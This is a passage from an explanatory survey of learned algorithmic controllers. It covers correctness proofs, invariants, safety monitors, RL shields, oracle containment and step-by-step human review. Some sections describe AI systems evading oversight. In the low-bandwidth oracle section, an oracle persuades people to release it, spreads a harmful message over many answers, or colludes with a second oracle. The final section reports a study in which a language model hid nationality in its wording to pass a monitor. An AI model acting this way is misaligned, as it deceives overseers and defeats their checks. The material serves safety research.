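| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |
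| Running other programs | 75 | 5 symbols | 4,335 | 500 symbols | 3 of 6 |

The last row's three successful runs used 75, 150 and 225 traces. To pass, a controller had to choose the expert's exact symbol and move at every step. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers whose digits are all nines takes 50,070,010 steps.

Papazov and colleagues tested arithmetic on ten random pairs of numbers at each length, plus every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777 and 444. All nine training runs for binary addition passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits, which can cause very long carries.

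Matching the training traces guarantees even less. Papazov and colleagues built a binary addition controller by hand that copies the expert perfectly on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. This faulty controller fits all the training data, and the larger networks they trained were big enough to represent it. Most of those networks still learned the correct method, and the researchers don't yet know why.

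### From a network to a table

The smallest of these networks has a memory of eleven 32-bit numbers, which can be in around 10¹⁰⁶ different states. No computer can check them all one at a time, so Papazov and colleagues used two methods to reduce each trained network to a small table of states.

For the first, they ran the network on sample inputs and recorded its memory after every step. They grouped memories that lay close together, and each group became a state. If the same state and symbol led to two different groups, they merged those groups. If two memories in a group led to different actions, they halved the distance that counted as close and started again.

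The other method uses a version of the controller in which every weight is a probability. After ordinary training, 5,000 further updates with a growing penalty push each probability towards 0 or 1. Choosing the most probable option everywhere then turns the controller into a table. This version was harder to train and never learned decimal arithmetic.

| Task | Expert's states | States found by grouping | States found by sharpening probabilities |
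|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Running other programs | 15 | 44 | 28 |

Papazov and colleagues have proofs that each of these eight extracted tables behaves exactly like the expert on every valid input. For the task of running other programs, a valid input is any correctly encoded program with any non-empty binary input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them.

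A proof divides a run into phases, such as "looking for the plus sign" or "carrying a 1 to the marker", and lists the states that the expert and the controller can be in during each phase. The phases are needed because an extracted table has more states than the expert, so the two can't be matched row by row. A program then confirms that, for every phase and every symbol that can occur in it, both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and go to the same next phase. The grouped table for binary addition has 27 phases and needs 50 such checks, while decimal multiplication needs 1,509.

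The program can't confirm that the list of phases is complete, so that has to be proved mathematically. For addition, the main step is to show that after k rounds, the top row holds the first number plus the value of the last k digits of the second. The marker is then k places to the left of where it started, and the rest of the row below is blank. These facts determine which symbols the controller can read in the next round, however long the numbers are.

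### From the table back to the network

The eight proofs concern the extracted tables. To extend them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further assumption for each method.

With grouping, they assume that no further run of the network, on any valid input, would change the extracted table. Their evidence is that the tables stopped changing as more runs were added. This evidence is good for binary addition, where the table stopped changing by the fourth of 100 runs, but weaker for decimal multiplication, where the table was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000.

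With sharpened probabilities, they assume that the network's memory stays close to the table's exact state throughout every run. Let ε be the furthest it ever strays and ρ the largest rounding error in any score. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over its nearest rival when the memory is exact. The network always picks the right action if

μ > ε + 2ρ,

where the 2 appears because rounding may lower the right action's score and raise its rival's at the same time. In the trained networks, the largest probability in each set was within about 0.00000024 of 1. But in the worst case, an error of that size at each step could add up over tens of millions of steps, so sharp probabilities alone don't prove that ε stays small.

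Anyone who needs a guarantee can avoid both assumptions by running the extracted table instead of the network. Training is then a way to find a program, much as it was in AlphaDev.

### Perfect test scores without a proof

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, measured how often a trained network is provably correct. The networks in their system, Neural NP4G, answer yes-or-no questions about family trees and graphs rather than issuing instructions. For example, a network might answer whether a person has a sister or whether a route of at most six steps leads from one point to another. Once a network is proved correct, later networks can use it as a building block.

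To check a network, a program first sorts all possible inputs into logical cases and calculates the range of the network's output in each. For one network trained on "has a father", the output is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the tree, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A negative output means "no", so this network computes exactly the rule "some y is the father of x". Another program then tries to prove that the extracted rule is equivalent to the intended one. It can find a proof, find a counterexample or fail to settle the question.

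Of 100 training runs, ten on each of ten main tasks, 74 ended in a proof of correctness, as did 22 of 40 runs on four auxiliary tasks. For routes of up to six steps, the ten networks answered correctly 97.56% of the time in tests, but eight of them had counterexamples.

Learning which people are sisters was one of the hardest tasks. Six of its ten runs made no errors on validation or test data, but the checker could prove only one of those six correct. It found no counterexample for the other five.

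In all, twelve networks had perfect scores but no proof of correctness. Hara and Watanabe showed that one was correct after simplifying its rule. Two others were meant to recognise points with a given number of outgoing connections, but they wrongly required the graph to contain a point that wasn't red as well. Every test graph happened to contain such a point, so Hara and Watanabe found the fault only when they examined the extracted rules and built graphs in which every point was red.

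A smaller experiment compared checkers of different strength on two tasks, reversing the arrows in a graph and making them two-way. One checker tested only some general properties of a correct answer, which a network that always outputs "yes" would also satisfy. After training on its counterexamples, it accepted the networks from all ten runs on each task, although four were wrong on the first task and eight on the second. An exact checker accepted no wrong networks, and training on its counterexamples raised the number of networks proved correct from five to eight on the first task and from two to five on the second.

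The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computers that run these networks round their results. Hara and Watanabe have not ruled out that rounding could change an answer from "no" to "yes".

### Controllers that depart from their teacher

In all of this work, researchers already had a correct rule to compare the network with. This limits the practical value of the proofs, because anyone with such a rule could run it instead of the network. A learned controller would be worth having only if it did better than any known method.

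Li and colleagues' best sorting controllers beat their hand-written teachers, so a mismatch with quicksort doesn't indicate an error. Comparing these controllers with quicksort therefore can't prove them correct.

Proving a learned controller correct would mean showing directly that the list always ends up in order. The table can supply part of the argument. Suppose a controller can swap only neighbours, and in every row where it issues a swap, the observation shows the two items in the wrong order. Each swap then removes one inversion, so the controller must eventually stop swapping. The environment ends the run as soon as the list is in order, so the proof must also show that the controller never gets stuck moving its indices back and forth without making another swap.

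A computer could check that the controller is correct for lists of ten different items by running it on all 3,628,800 orders. Proving it correct for every length requires an argument specific to that particular table, and there may not be a simple one.

### Why there is no general method

No procedure can find such an argument for every controller once the controllers are Turing-complete. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes, such as adding two numbers correctly, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

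This is because we can turn any program N into a new one that first runs N and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly if and only if N finishes. A procedure that could recognise every correct addition program could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

Testing has a similar limit. Papazov and colleagues prove that no procedure can calculate, for any two of their grid controllers, a length L such that if the two behave alike on all inputs up to L, they behave alike on all inputs. They take a program N and build two controllers that, given an input of length n, both simulate N for n steps. If N has finished by then, the controllers end with different actions; otherwise they act the same. They agree on every input only if N never finishes, so anyone who could calculate L could again solve Turing's problem.

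Both results rule out a method that works for every controller, but people can still prove properties of particular ones, as the eight proofs show. A general checker is also possible if it is allowed to sometimes give no answer, as Hara and Watanabe's does, or reject a safe program, as the eBPF verifier does.

### When the program is in the data

One of the experts that Papazov and colleagues' controllers learned to copy is a universal interpreter, which carries out any program written on the grid. The program is a table with one row for each combination of state and symbol. Each row gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The controller can jump in a single step to any of three movable bookmarks, which mark its place on the simulated tape, in the table and within the current instruction.

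The controller was trained on traces of five programs. With its weights fixed, it then ran ten programs. Five of these were new, including one that reverses a string and one that copies a string. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps.

The proof guarantees that the extracted table will carry out every program faithfully, but what it does depends almost entirely on the program. With one program table on the grid it reverses a string, and with another it flips every bit. Whether it ever stops also depends on the program, and Turing proved that no procedure can predict this for every program. To know what the controller will do, someone has to examine the data on the grid and find out who can write there.

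Xiao and colleagues' frozen core raises the same issue, because the proof covers how the core runs a program but not whether the program is right for the job. By contrast, if the knapsack controller's table matches its depth-first teacher's, the controller carries out the same search for any item weights and values.

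## What can an interface guarantee whatever the network has learned?

A proof that a trained network is correct may no longer hold once someone retrains the network. Guarantees that come from the interface alone hold for every possible set of weights, including random ones, so a designer can establish them before training starts. They are weaker than a full proof of correctness, and they depend on the environment's code and on any world model the rules rely on.

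### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that stays true whichever permitted instructions the controller chooses. In the sorting interfaces of Li and colleagues, one invariant is that the list holds the items it started with, in some order. A proof by induction shows that the statement is true at the start and that no single instruction can make it false.

- **Start.** Before the first instruction, the list is the input itself, so it is trivially a rearrangement of the input.
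- **Step.** Suppose the list is still a rearrangement after t instructions. If the next instruction is a swap, two items trade places, and none disappears, changes or appears twice. Any other instruction changes only the index variables or the call stack and leaves the list alone. Either way, the list is a rearrangement after t + 1 instructions.

The statement is therefore true after any number of instructions. The argument does not depend on the weights, the observation or the training. For the interface with neighbouring swaps, we need to check only 28 instructions rather than every possible policy.

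The invariant guarantees that the list keeps all its items, but not that they end up sorted. A controller that endlessly swaps the first two items satisfies it. Li and colleagues' first controller also satisfied it when it failed on longer lists, leaving them complete but in the wrong order. The short sorting program that turned 5, 5 into 0, 5 had a worse fault. It lost an item, which was possible because its instructions copy one value over another. A program built only from swaps cannot do this.

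A statement I passes the test if it is true at the start and if, for every state x of the environment and every instruction a, I(x) implies I(a(x)), where a(x) is the state after instruction a.

Some true statements fail this test. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and the only instruction adds 2. The counter never reaches 7, but "the counter is not 7" fails because adding 2 to 5 makes it false. "The counter is even" passes, and it implies that the counter is never 7. Finding such a stronger statement is often the hard part of the proof.

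Designers can also deliberately build in invariants. If the knapsack environment records a bag as the best so far only when it is within the weight limit, the recorded bag is never too heavy, however badly the controller searches. That bag may still be empty or poorly chosen.

### Rules about what happened earlier

Whether an instruction is acceptable can depend on the past. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may read files and send messages, but may not send a message after reading a file. A monitor, which is a program that checks each step just before it takes effect, can enforce this rule by storing one bit that records whether a file has been read. If a file has been read and the program tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program. Storing the bit turns a rule about history into a rule about the current state, so the same kind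 of induction applies.

Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it knows only the steps so far and can only stop the run. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken it, no later step can repair the damage.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

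Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Each requires that a particular bad thing never happens, such as someone other than the owner opening a file. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, the next step might serve them. It becomes one if it sets a limit, as in "nobody waits more than a minute".

A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request, because it cannot stop the clock from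 reaching the deadline.

The monitor could refuse all requests, so that no deadline ever arose. Basin and colleagues rule this out because they also require a monitor to leave acceptable runs alone. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may stop harmless runs and, in the extreme case, forbids everything. A run stopped before its first step does nothing bad, but it also does nothing useful, so a monitor of this kind cannot guarantee that a task gets done.

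### Events that nobody can disable

Control engineers had met the same difficulty in factories. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a theory of supervisors, which watch the events in a system and disable some of them. A supervisor can keep a machine from starting, for example, but cannot keep it from breaking down. The theory uses four sets:

- L contains every sequence of events that the system could produce without a supervisor.
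- K contains the sequences that the designer is willing to allow.
- K̄ contains every beginning of a sequence in K.
- Σu contains the events that the supervisor cannot disable.

The specification K is controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

A set K of acceptable event sequences is controllable if, whenever an event that the supervisor cannot disable could follow an acceptable beginning, the longer sequence is also an acceptable beginning. If K is not empty and contains every beginning of its own sequences, Ramadge and Wonham's theory says that a supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour in K if and only if K is controllable.

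Suppose a machine has four events: start, finish, break down and repair. The rule "the machine never breaks down" is not controllable, because "start" is allowed and a breakdown, which violates the rule, can follow it. "At most one breakdown" is not controllable either, because a second breakdown could follow the allowed sequence "start, break down, repair, start".

Every specification has a largest controllable part, which gives the least restrictive supervisor that enforces the specification. For the first rule, that supervisor never lets the machine start. For the second, it lets the machine run until its first breakdown but does not let it restart after the repair.

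The interface can disable any of a learned controller's instructions, but it cannot disable events that the controller doesn't cause. In the sorting tasks, the controller's instructions are the only events, so Σu, the set of uncontrollable events, is empty and every specification is controllable. For a robot that works among people, Σu includes what those people do, just as it includes breakdowns for the machine that can break down, so some specifications may not be controllable.

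Ramadge and Wonham also apply the theory to a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can lock every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the supervisor needs only two states. When both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can get back. Both requirements hold whichever unlocked doors the animals choose.

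The number of steps in the calculation grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially as a system gains parts. Ten machines with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states.

Using a separate supervisor for each rule keeps each calculation small, but together the supervisors can stop the whole system. For example, if one supervisor lets machine A start only after machine B, and another lets B start only after A, both rules hold but neither machine ever runs. Ramadge and Wonham give a test for such conflicts.

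### Masks and shields

Researchers in reinforcement learning have applied these ideas in two ways. A mask removes forbidden instructions from the list for each step before the controller chooses. If the controller gives three instructions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. A filter lets the controller choose freely, then replaces any forbidden choice with a permitted one. A component that does either is called a shield.

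A shield has to look ahead. If a car is speeding towards a cliff, a filter that steps in only when the next move would take it over the edge is too late to help. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute their shields as follows:

1. Write the rule as a small machine that tracks the relevant history.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment that lists everything that might happen after each instruction.
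3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome for the controller.
4. Discard every state in which the rule is already broken, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a discarded one. Repeat until nothing changes.
5. Permit an instruction only if all its possible outcomes are among the states that remain.

By construction, every remaining state has at least one permitted instruction, and each permitted instruction leads to another remaining state. A run that starts in a remaining state therefore always stays in one. This invariant holds for any learner, as long as the model covers everything that can happen.

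In one example, a water tank must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, which would take a tank at 94 litres to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3. These thresholds are computed automatically from a game with 602 states, which took less than a second.

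Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

| Setting | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent; on one map, also don't linger on bombs | Only robots without a shield were penalised for violations; shielded ones tended to learn faster |
| Simulated car | Don't hit the walls | The shielded car never crashed; the other was still crashing at the end of training |
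| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without rescued divers | Similar scores, and no violations with the shield |
| Water tank | As above | Both learned the best policy, the shielded learner much sooner |

A learner whose bad choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the learner for each replaced choice, or just giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither method guarantees that the final policy makes no unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training. On one of the grids, the robot found the best route only when it submitted a ranked list of three moves, the shield picked the first safe one, and replaced moves brought no penalty.

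These shields forbid an instruction if it could possibly lead to a violation. Where chance plays a part, that may rule out almost everything. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that permits a chosen amount of risk instead. For each state x and instruction a, it calculates

risk(x, a) = Σ p(x′ | x, a) × r(x′),

where the sum covers every possible next state x′ and r(x′) is the lowest probability of an eventual violation from there. Suppose a step along a cliff has a 10% chance of ending on a tile where even the best continuation carries a 5% risk, and otherwise ends somewhere completely safe. The risk of the step is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits it, and one with a threshold of 0.001 does not. If every instruction exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

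Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents without a shield learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield, set to a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. In a second task, an opponent patrolled the grid. Shielded agents with a threshold of zero soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent, while unshielded agents never learned to avoid it.

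The threshold limits the risk of each choice, not of the whole run. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk a hundred times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one accident, even though the shield permitted every step. A threshold of zero prevents this build-up if the run starts in a state from which the agent can avoid all risk.

The software has to list every state of its model, so it works only for small problems. Someone also has to supply the model and the code that translates each observation into one of the model's states. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes similarly restricting agents' actions to a permitted set for language models, which act in much less orderly surroundings.

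### What restriction costs

Restricting the instructions cannot improve the best possible policy, because every policy that remains was available before. It can still help training by preventing many useless attempts, as the shielding experiments show. But when good policies need the forbidden actions, the restriction greatly limits how well the controller can perform.

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, measured that price in a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. Their controllers choose among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering ten times a second. The researchers limited acceleration and jerk, which is how suddenly the acceleration changes, first to the extremes of human driving and then to what seated passengers find comfortable. They trained on 80,000 traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 others:

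| Limits | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Comfortable driving | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Collisions were almost five times as common with the comfort limits, but the unrestricted controllers avoided collisions partly by driving in ways no human would. They exceeded even the aggressive limits on more than a quarter of their steps, with jerk up to 46 times the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that such results reflect what the simulator allows more than how well the policy drives.

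The comparison between the two sets of limits is more informative, because both allow only driving that people actually do. When the limits changed from aggressive to comfortable, the share of goals reached fell by about four percentage points and collisions rose by more than a third. The tighter limits rule out some of the hard braking and swerving that avoids accidents.

How the interface applies a limit also matters. The simplest method cuts every excessive command back to the nearest permitted value. At high speed, only gentle steering is permitted, so many of the 91 choices then produce the same movement and the controller loses fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead spread the 91 choices over whatever range is currently permitted. Under the aggressive limits, the controller then reached slightly more goals and had slightly fewer collisions. Under the comfortable limits,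 it reached more goals but had slightly more collisions (2.27% against 2.12%). With this method, the same choice can produce different movements at different moments, so they also had to add the current limits and the previous action to the observation.

Another part of the lost performance comes from adding limits only after training. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, with hard limits on position and speed. If a movement would cross a limit, the method shortens it to end exactly at the boundary, without changing its direction. The network trains with this correction in place, so it can learn to aim along the boundary instead of into it.

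Every step obeyed the limits. With limits on both position and speed, average success on four tasks rose from 75.25% to 81.5% for one robot model and barely changed for another, from 83.25% to 83%. Projection, a method that moves forbidden actions back into the permitted region, cut the second model's success to 75.5%. The limits still left room to do these tasks well, which is probably why they barely reduced success.

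### A short list of answers

The same approach appears in proposals for containing AI systems far more capable than people. Some of these proposals concern oracles, which are AI systems that can act only by answering questions. An oracle's answers could still do harm, for example by persuading someone to give it more control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of the messages it could write would lead to its release. One of their remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a fixed list that contains no such message.

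When a system must answer by picking one of k entries from a fixed list, a reader who knows the list learns only which entry it picked. Since b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ entries, the choice carries at most log₂ k bits. That is 1 bit for "yes" or "no", 5 bits for 32 answers and 10 bits for 1,024. A free reply of 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, can carry about 4,755 bits. The log₂ k limit holds however intelligent the system is, as long as the reader cannot pick up anything else, such as how long the answer took.

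The limit applies to each answer, so the total information a system can send grows with the number of answers. The knapsack controller picks one of six instructions at each step, which conveys up to 2.6 bits, so a run of 200 steps can carry about 517 bits. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke want the reward for each answer to depend on that answer alone. A system that optimized for later rewards could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking replies.

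The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure its consequences. If a fund manager sells everything whenever the oracle answers "sell", a single bit decides whether the whole fund is sold. Giving an answer can also make it true. If the oracle picks one company from a list of those whose shares might rise, that company's shares may rise because investors hear of the choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

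The restriction makes some questions awkward to ask. For example, if the oracle is asked which research project on a list will succeed, funding only the project it recommends would leave nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

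Checking instructions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. In Schneider's example, reading a file and sending a message are each harmless, but together they can reveal the file's contents. Likewise, a rule that caps every payment at $100 permits fifty payments of $100.

Six instructions can form more than 60 million different sequences of ten, so checking every combination one by one is impractical. Instead, the designer can write the rule about the result and have the interface store whatever it needs to check that rule. For example, an interface that keeps a running total can cap the sum of payments instead of only capping each one. The game calculation used to build a shield covers sequences of every length without listing them.

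This works only if one component keeps track of everything relevant. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a designer who trusts any message of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designer could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the other 5. Each would choose from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and some might be dangerous. If both oracles would gain from a dangerous combination, each could supply half of it.

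Their solution is to check the first answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking for the second answer. If nobody can judge the first answer without the second, the method is unsafe, and the designer has to break the question down differently or check the full list of combinations.

### When the model or the rule is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. The water tank's shield assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres a second. If someone fits a larger pipe that delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. The proof about swaps also assumes, among other things, that the code for Swap is correct and that no other program is changing the list at the same time.

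Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game in which any state where the environment has contradicted the model counts as a win for the controller. This is reasonable because a shield cannot account for events that its model excludes. However, a shield built exactly this way permits every instruction once it has detected such a contradiction in operation. It is safer to treat the contradiction as an alarm and switch to a fallback such as braking or shutting down.

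A designer can also make the guarantee more robust by assuming that the worst outcome always happens, instead of estimating how likely each outcome is. Pranger and Könighofer do this for the patrolling opponent. The guarantee then no longer depends on getting the probabilities right, but it may still fail if the model leaves out an outcome. This assumption also makes the shield more restrictive.

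Even with a perfect model, the rule can be wrong. The comfort limits in the driving study guaranteed comfort, but the cars collided more often. A rule that ranked safety above comfort would have to allow harder braking when a collision was close, and it would need a model to determine when that was.

A bad rule is easier to find than a bad policy. The water tank's rule is four lines long, and an engineer can read it, dispute it and change it without retraining anything. Logging every instruction that a shield blocks also helps, because engineers can then spot a rule that often blocks sensible actions.

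### Leaks through permitted choices

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data and be sure that it does not pass the data on. Forbidding the program to send messages is not enough, because anyone who can watch it may learn something from its permitted actions. If a controller must carry out ten harmless instructions but can choose their order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so its choice can carry about 21.8 bits, enough for a six-digit PIN. The timing of the instructions can carry more.

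A monitor that stops forbidden steps cannot enforce "no information leaks" exactly, because the rule fails the first of Schneider's conditions. If the controller did A before B, whether that order leaked a secret depends on whether the controller would have done B first if the secret had been different. The monitor never observes that other run, so it cannot check this.

The practical solution is to enforce a stricter rule, such as "no message after reading a file", which blocks many harmless messages but which a monitor can apply. If the designer fixes the order and timing of the instructions, the controller has no way to signal. If the controller must keep some freedom, the designer can count and limit the choices visible from outside, as with the oracle's list.

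A designer can also keep the secret out of the controller's observations. If neither the observations nor the training depends on the secret, the controller behaves the same way whatever the secret is, so its choices reveal nothing about the secret, however many bits they could carry.

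## Can people check a controller one instruction at a time?

A shield blocks instructions that would break a stated rule, but many bad choices break no rule. For example, a sorting controller can swap the same two items forever using only permitted instructions. To catch this mistake as it happens, someone has to judge whether each instruction is a good choice, which is much easier with some interfaces than others.

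The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up this problem in a February 2016 blog post, *Approval-directed algorithm learning*. An approval-directed system takes whichever action it expects a human reviewer to rate most highly, and gets no reward for how the run turns out. Christiano wanted to apply this to controllers that learn algorithms, where the actions are tiny internal operations such as writing to memory.

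### The trouble with memory location 1724

Suppose a controller issues the instruction "write the current input to memory location 1724". A reviewer can't rate it, because its effect depends on what the controller does later. If later steps treat the value in location 1724 as the smallest item found so far, the instruction is right only when the current input is the smallest so far. If no later step reads that location, the instruction does nothing useful. To tell which case applies, the reviewer would need to know the rest of the policy, which is stored in the network's weights and changes during training.

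End-to-end training, which adjusts every weight to improve the final result, avoids this difficulty. The network learns to write and read at the same time, so any convention works as long as the network uses it for both, and people don't need to know what it is.

Christiano concluded that people can review a controller step by step only if they can understand the program's state and the state's meaning is fixed independently of the policy. An interface can meet one requirement without the other. If a fixed program encodes each sentence as 500 numbers, those numbers have a definite meaning, but nobody can read them. People can read a memory full of English words, but a network might have learned to give those words other meanings, such as writing "Tuesday" when it needs to carry a one in addition.

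When an interface meets both requirements, a reviewer can check each instruction as the controller issues it. If location 1724 is defined to hold the smallest item found so far, writing a larger item there is a mistake, whatever the controller does next.

The reviewer also needs enough information to guide the system's choice. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that the reviewer must know everything the system knows, but doesn't need to know more. His example is a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the system has no idea which box contains it, the reviewer doesn't need to know either.

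### Terms, views and registers

Christiano's interface stores all data as terms. A term is a phrase in ordinary language with gaps filled by other terms, such as "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2". The numbers are pointers to those other terms, which may contain pointers of their own, so a short phrase can represent a list of a million items.

The controller never receives a whole term. It has five to seven registers, each holding a view, which shows some of a term's text and leaves the rest behind pointers. A reviewer can therefore read everything the controller has in front of it in a few seconds. There are five instructions:

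| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| No-op | Changes nothing |
| Clear | Empties a register to make room |
| Examine | Replaces a pointer with the text behind it |
| Query | Puts a question to a fresh copy of the controller, which has its own registers, and receives the answer |
| Return | Ends the current call and hands back an answer |

One of Christiano's examples is finding the length of a list. These five situations are enough for a list of any length, provided that the controller can also add one to a number:

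| What the registers show | Instruction |
|---|---|
| "What is the length of #1?" | Examine #1 |
| The same, and #1 is "the empty list" | Return "zero" |
| The same question, but #1 is "the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3" | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
| The same, and the answer is #4 | Query "What is one more than #4?" |
| The same, and the answer is #5 | Return #5 |

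For the list 7, 4, the first copy calls a second copy to find the length of the list that contains only 4. The second copy calls a third on the empty list. The third returns zero, the second returns one and the first returns two.

Christiano called this style annotated functional programming. Functional programs build new data instead of overwriting old data, and the annotations are words describing what each piece of data is. The Clear instruction empties a register but doesn't change the term that was in it, so any other copy with a pointer to that term can still read the same text.

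The interface keeps meanings fixed by preventing copies from overwriting data. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, reviewed Christiano's designs in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. It pointed out that if one copy could change data that distant copies rely on, nobody could say clearly what that copy should do. Without overwriting, each copy's job is to return whatever would most help the copy that called it.

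### Why correct steps give a correct answer

A reviewer judges each step assuming that every answer received so far is right. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the reviewer assumes that #4 is the length of #3 and checks only that one more than #4 is then the length of the whole list.

The rest of the argument is by induction on the length of the list. The answer for the empty list is right. If the steps in the table and the answers for all lists of n items are right, then the answers for all lists of n + 1 items are right too. People can therefore check the answers without following the whole run, much as they could show that swaps never lose an item without following every possible run.

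The argument has a gap, because it doesn't cover runs that never return an answer. If a controller received "What is the length of #1?" and passed exactly the same question to a new copy, the step would look sound, since a correct answer from the new copy would also answer the original question. But every copy would do the same, and the run would never end. Ought's taxonomy describes a remedy in which each copy has a budget of calls and must deduct any call it makes from that budget, so every run stops, though perhaps without an answer.

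A correct answer also doesn't show that the steps were correct. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference* (2024) looks at language models that justify an answer with a tree of smaller claims. It notes that it is not uncommon for systems to reach the right conclusion through a flawed breakdown.

Ought's taxonomy notes that a chain of terms can serve as a Turing machine's tape, so the interface is Turing-complete even though it has only five instructions.

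### Limiting a controller and judging it

Christiano's interface has a different purpose from most of those that Li and colleagues built. Their knapsack interface strictly limits what a controller can do, but many of its instructions are hard to judge on their own. For example, the depth-first teacher puts in an item that makes the bag too heavy, which looks like a mistake unless you know that its next call detects the excess and returns. Whether MoveVar(−1) is a good choice depends entirely on which search the controller is carrying out.

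Christiano's interface lets people judge each step, but it doesn't limit what the controller can work out. If someone asks how to pick a lock and the controller takes every step correctly, it will produce a method for picking locks. Reviewers would have to refuse the question, or a designer would have to restrict what happens to the answer.

A system could combine the two aims by working out its decision through a universal interface that people can read, then acting through a short list of instructions with built-in limits. A reviewer would check the reasoning, and the limits would still hold if the reviewer missed something.

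### When the words stop meaning what they say

Ordinary language is less precise than memory addresses. "The largest city" may mean the largest by area or by population. If one copy asks the question in one sense and another answers it in the other, both steps look fine but the result is wrong. A controller can add a pointer to the original task, so that the copy answering can work out which sense is useful. This makes misunderstandings rarer but does not rule them out.

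A network can also learn to use words differently from its reviewers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately produced this in a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that handled simulated loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan turned out, but the model was not supposed to use it. The model first rewrote the application, a monitor checked the new version for references to nationality, and the model then decided on the loan from that version. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its wording, so the text passed the monitor and the model could still use nationality in its decision.

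This was a real case of the "Tuesday" problem. The rewritten applications were in readable English, but training had given some of the wording a second meaning. This could happen because the first step earned more reward when it helped the second step.

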